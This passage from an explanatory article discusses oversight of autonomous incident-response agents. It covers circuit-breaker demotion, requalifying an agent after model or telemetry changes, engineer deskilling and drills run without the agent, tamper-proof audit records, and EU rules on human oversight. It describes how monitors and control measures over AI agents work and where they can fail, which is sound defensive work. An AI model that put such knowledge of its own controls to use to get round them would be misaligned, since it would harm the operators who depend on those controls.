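Demoting an agent can rest on weaker evidence than promoting it, because a mistaken demotion adds little work. Approving 30 restarts a week, for example, takes two and a half hours. A single severe error, such as a restart that stops a whole site, should be enough to demote the agent.

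Malik reports automatic demotion at two levels in Microsoft's cloud network. Each category of incident has a circuit breaker that lowers the agent's authority in that category if the failure rate passes a threshold within a set time. A second breaker monitors all categories together and can return the whole system to giving advice. This is useful because a faulty update might raise failures slightly in twenty categories without crossing the threshold in any of them. Repeated overrides by engineers also trigger a review and possibly a demotion.

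Malik does not give the thresholds or the number of times the breakers have tripped. An operator who copies the design should set a minimum number of cases as well as a failure rate, because one failure in two attempts is already 50%.

### Which evidence survives a change

Operators change agents and services far more often than agents fail badly. Each change leaves some of the earlier evidence intact.

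| What changed | Evidence that still counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of the gateway; verified causes of past incidents | Replays, false alarms in a sandbox, shadow mode |
| Prompt or troubleshooting guide | The same | Replays for every action class, because a note about one can affect others |
| Tool | Tests of the existing tools' limits | Gateway tests of the new tool, alone and combined with the others; replays |
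| Telemetry format | Tests of undo and of permissions | Replays with old telemetry converted to the new format; the gateway's own readings |
| Service design | Little except the agent's general skill | Everything, starting with the list of actions and their possible harm |

The gateway's tests remain valid under a new model because the gateway's rules do not depend on how the agent reasons, but a change in telemetry may invalidate them. If the shop's monitoring starts to report load as a fraction instead of a percentage, a site at 95% will appear as 0.95, well below a limit of 70. The agent and the gateway would then make the same mistake, although the shop built the gateway to be independent.

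A new service design can remove the basis for an action. Zhao and colleagues note that a method that restarts an instance depends on the assumption that instances are replaceable, and that such assumptions differ between architectures. If the shop moved its payment program to a serverless platform, where the cloud provider runs the code and manages the machines, there would generally be no particular server to restart, and the record of 450 good restarts would no longer apply.

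### Full requalification or a shorter test

Repeating the whole promotion trial after every change is the safest course. It would take the shop about ten weeks and 25 hours of approvals if the new version made no errors. If the shop changed its model twice a year, restarts would need approval for 20 weeks out of 52. A team facing that delay may put off useful updates or stop reporting small ones.

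A shorter test compares the new version with the old one. The shop already has 113 groups of restarts whose causes an engineer has verified. It can replay them and count how often the two versions choose different actions. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if they disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the versions agree on all 113 groups, the shop can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than about 2.6% of similar cases. Since the old version's error rate was below 5%, the new one's is probably below 8%. That misses the original standard, so the shop would have to decide beforehand that a possible increase of three percentage points is acceptable for restarts, where the gateway limits the harm.

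The 113 groups are also limited to incidents in which the old version chose to restart something, so testing on them can't show whether the new version restarts servers the old one would have left alone. The shop should add to them alerts that needed no action, then return the new version to shadow mode for about four weeks while the old one continues to work unattended. Engineers need to examine only the cases where the two versions differ. Four weeks would bring only about 30 groups of restarts, too few to establish an error rate by themselves, but they would include the current month's faults and telemetry.

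The shorter test is reasonable for a new model or prompt when the action is a restart and the old version is still available for comparison. After a new service design or a severe error, the shop should requalify the agent in full. After a severe error, the test must also include cases like the one that went wrong and new cases that nobody used while fixing the error.

### Whether people can still take over

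Stopping or demoting an agent assumes that engineers can do its work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation undermines this assumption. A designer who automates whatever is easy leaves people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate and gives them less practice for them.

She identified several mechanisms. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be proficient at running it. People develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and they forget what they rarely need. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks a picture of the current situation. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, as preventive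 restarts do with the shop's faulty cache. In an emergency, people may also lose the computer displays they have learned to depend on.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training. Her paper is an argument supported by studies of industrial operators and does not measure how fast skill declines.

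Engineers describe the same worry today. Palcuie says that senior responders are good because they have been through bad incidents, and that junior engineers will no longer learn on the easy ones. He also worries that engineers will have less reason to remove the cause of a fault if an agent quietly handles it instead of the fault waking them up. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a similar argument from Uptime Labs, which sells incident training and so has an interest in the conclusion.

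Measurements of skill loss come mostly from other fields, and they conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI for others, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

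*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI, over 5,013 procedures. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the result does not rule out a real loss, because the 95% interval extends to a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

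In both studies, the doctors still did every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. An unattended agent does the whole task, so engineers could lose more practice than these doctors did.

Research on learning suggests that the effect of AI assistance on skill depends on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. In a supervised test of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant instead raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. People chose how to use the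 assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree, calling it "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual skills that don't scale. They want engineers to move from responding to incidents to designing limits, curating the data used to test agents, and governing what agents do. Engineers typing commands can't keep pace with AI-written code, and practising those commands takes time away from designing better limits.

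### An outage that also disables the agent

A rare outage shows where each view is right. Suppose a network fault cuts off two of the shop's three sites and the model that runs its agent. Dozens of servers fail, the agent's summaries stop, and the database's standby copy falls behind. Palcuie's team already faces a version of this problem when Claude is down, because it has to repair Claude without Claude's help.

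Google is right about the restarts. Engineers don't need to be quick at restarting servers one at a time, because a tested script can restart fifty. The other decisions can't be prepared as fully. An engineer has to read raw telemetry, judge whether the standby is good enough to use, and choose a recovery order that won't overload the surviving site. AWS's engineers had to make decisions like these in October 2025, when they had no established procedure for the expired leases.

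Well-designed limits prevent many outages, but engineers still need to know how to recover from the rest. Google's red button works only if people can act while the agents are paused, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how those people will stay in practice. The shop should therefore accept that its engineers will become slower at routine commands, but have them regularly practise diagnosis, the sequence for restoring services, and the few actions that could lose customer orders.

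The agent only partly explains the engineers' lack of practice. The shop fails over its database twice a year, so with four engineers on the rota, each would do it about once every two years even without an agent.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies, using events known to the trainer but not the trainee. Training people only to follow procedures would not prepare them for such faults. According to a talk published by InfoQ, companies tell engineers to just run the runbook, then rely on their expertise when it fails.

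For the shop, a programme of drills could look like this:

- **Every month**, the gateway blocks the agent for one daytime shift, and the engineer on duty diagnoses and restarts servers herself. This also tests the stop.
- **Every quarter**, a colleague breaks a copy of the payment service in a way the engineer does not know about. She works without the agent, its summaries or its dashboards.
- **Twice a year**, the quarterly drill begins halfway through an action, with a site partly drained and the agent dead. The engineer has to establish the state of production from the gateway's records.
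- **Once a year**, the team fails over the real database at a quiet hour, with every engineer taking a turn on the test copy beforehand.

Each drill should produce a measurement, such as the minutes until the first correct mitigation. If that time rises from 15 minutes to 40 over a year, the engineers have lost skill. The team can then schedule more practice or return some action classes to the approval step, where engineers at least see the cases.

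### Who answers for an unattended action

When an engineer approves a restart, the restart can be traced to her. HeadTopics reports that Delta links every agent action to the person who requested it. An action that an agent takes unprompted and unattended has no approver or requester. The on-call engineer is a poor substitute, since she may have been asleep when the agent acted. InfoQ describes the resulting accountability gap, in which people remain responsible for decisions but lose the expertise to make them confidently.

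The person who signed the promotion is the natural owner of the decision to reverse it, because she decided that actions of this kind could go ahead without approval. At the shop, that is the head of the payments team. She needs the authority to demote this class of action and the time to read the audits. If she leaves, restarts should require approval again until somebody else signs.

She also needs a record that the agent can't edit. For each action, it should hold the agent's identity and version, the evidence it used, the policy that allowed the action, the gateway's checks and the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a complete, unalterable record from which authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did. Such a record does not settle who is to blame, and Malik concedes that technical mechanisms alone do not resolve accountability in critical infrastructure.

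The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that protect people, property or the physical infrastructure, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that controls a data centre's fire protection could therefore be high-risk, but one that restarts payment servers probably would not be.

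For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to halt the system in a safe state, so a button that only freezes a half-finished change is not enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

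The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (Regulation 2022/2554), has applied to banks, payment institutions and other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It would normally cover a shop's payment company but not the shop itself, if the shop only collects money for its own goods. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their IT systems in a controlled way. Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for IT risk, and under Article 28 the firm remains fully responsible when it uses an outside supplier. A bank therefore can't pass responsibility for an agent's rollback to the agent's vendor. DORA does not mention AI agents, so a firm that wants a standing policy to count as approval should discuss this with its financial supervisor beforehand.

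**Guidance from cyber agencies** is not binding, but it indicates what an investigator may ask after an incident. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers AI in industrial control systems and advises operators to maintain oversight of the AI and include it in their incident response plans.

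It is still unclear how much human oversight is enough. According to InfoQ, 2026 research by NIST, the US standards institute, found too little study of how people and AI systems influence each other, and no settled balance between automated and human-checked monitoring. An operator who has to defend an unattended action can at least produce the signed promotion, the gateway's record of the action, and the results of the last drill in which an engineer did the work without the agent.
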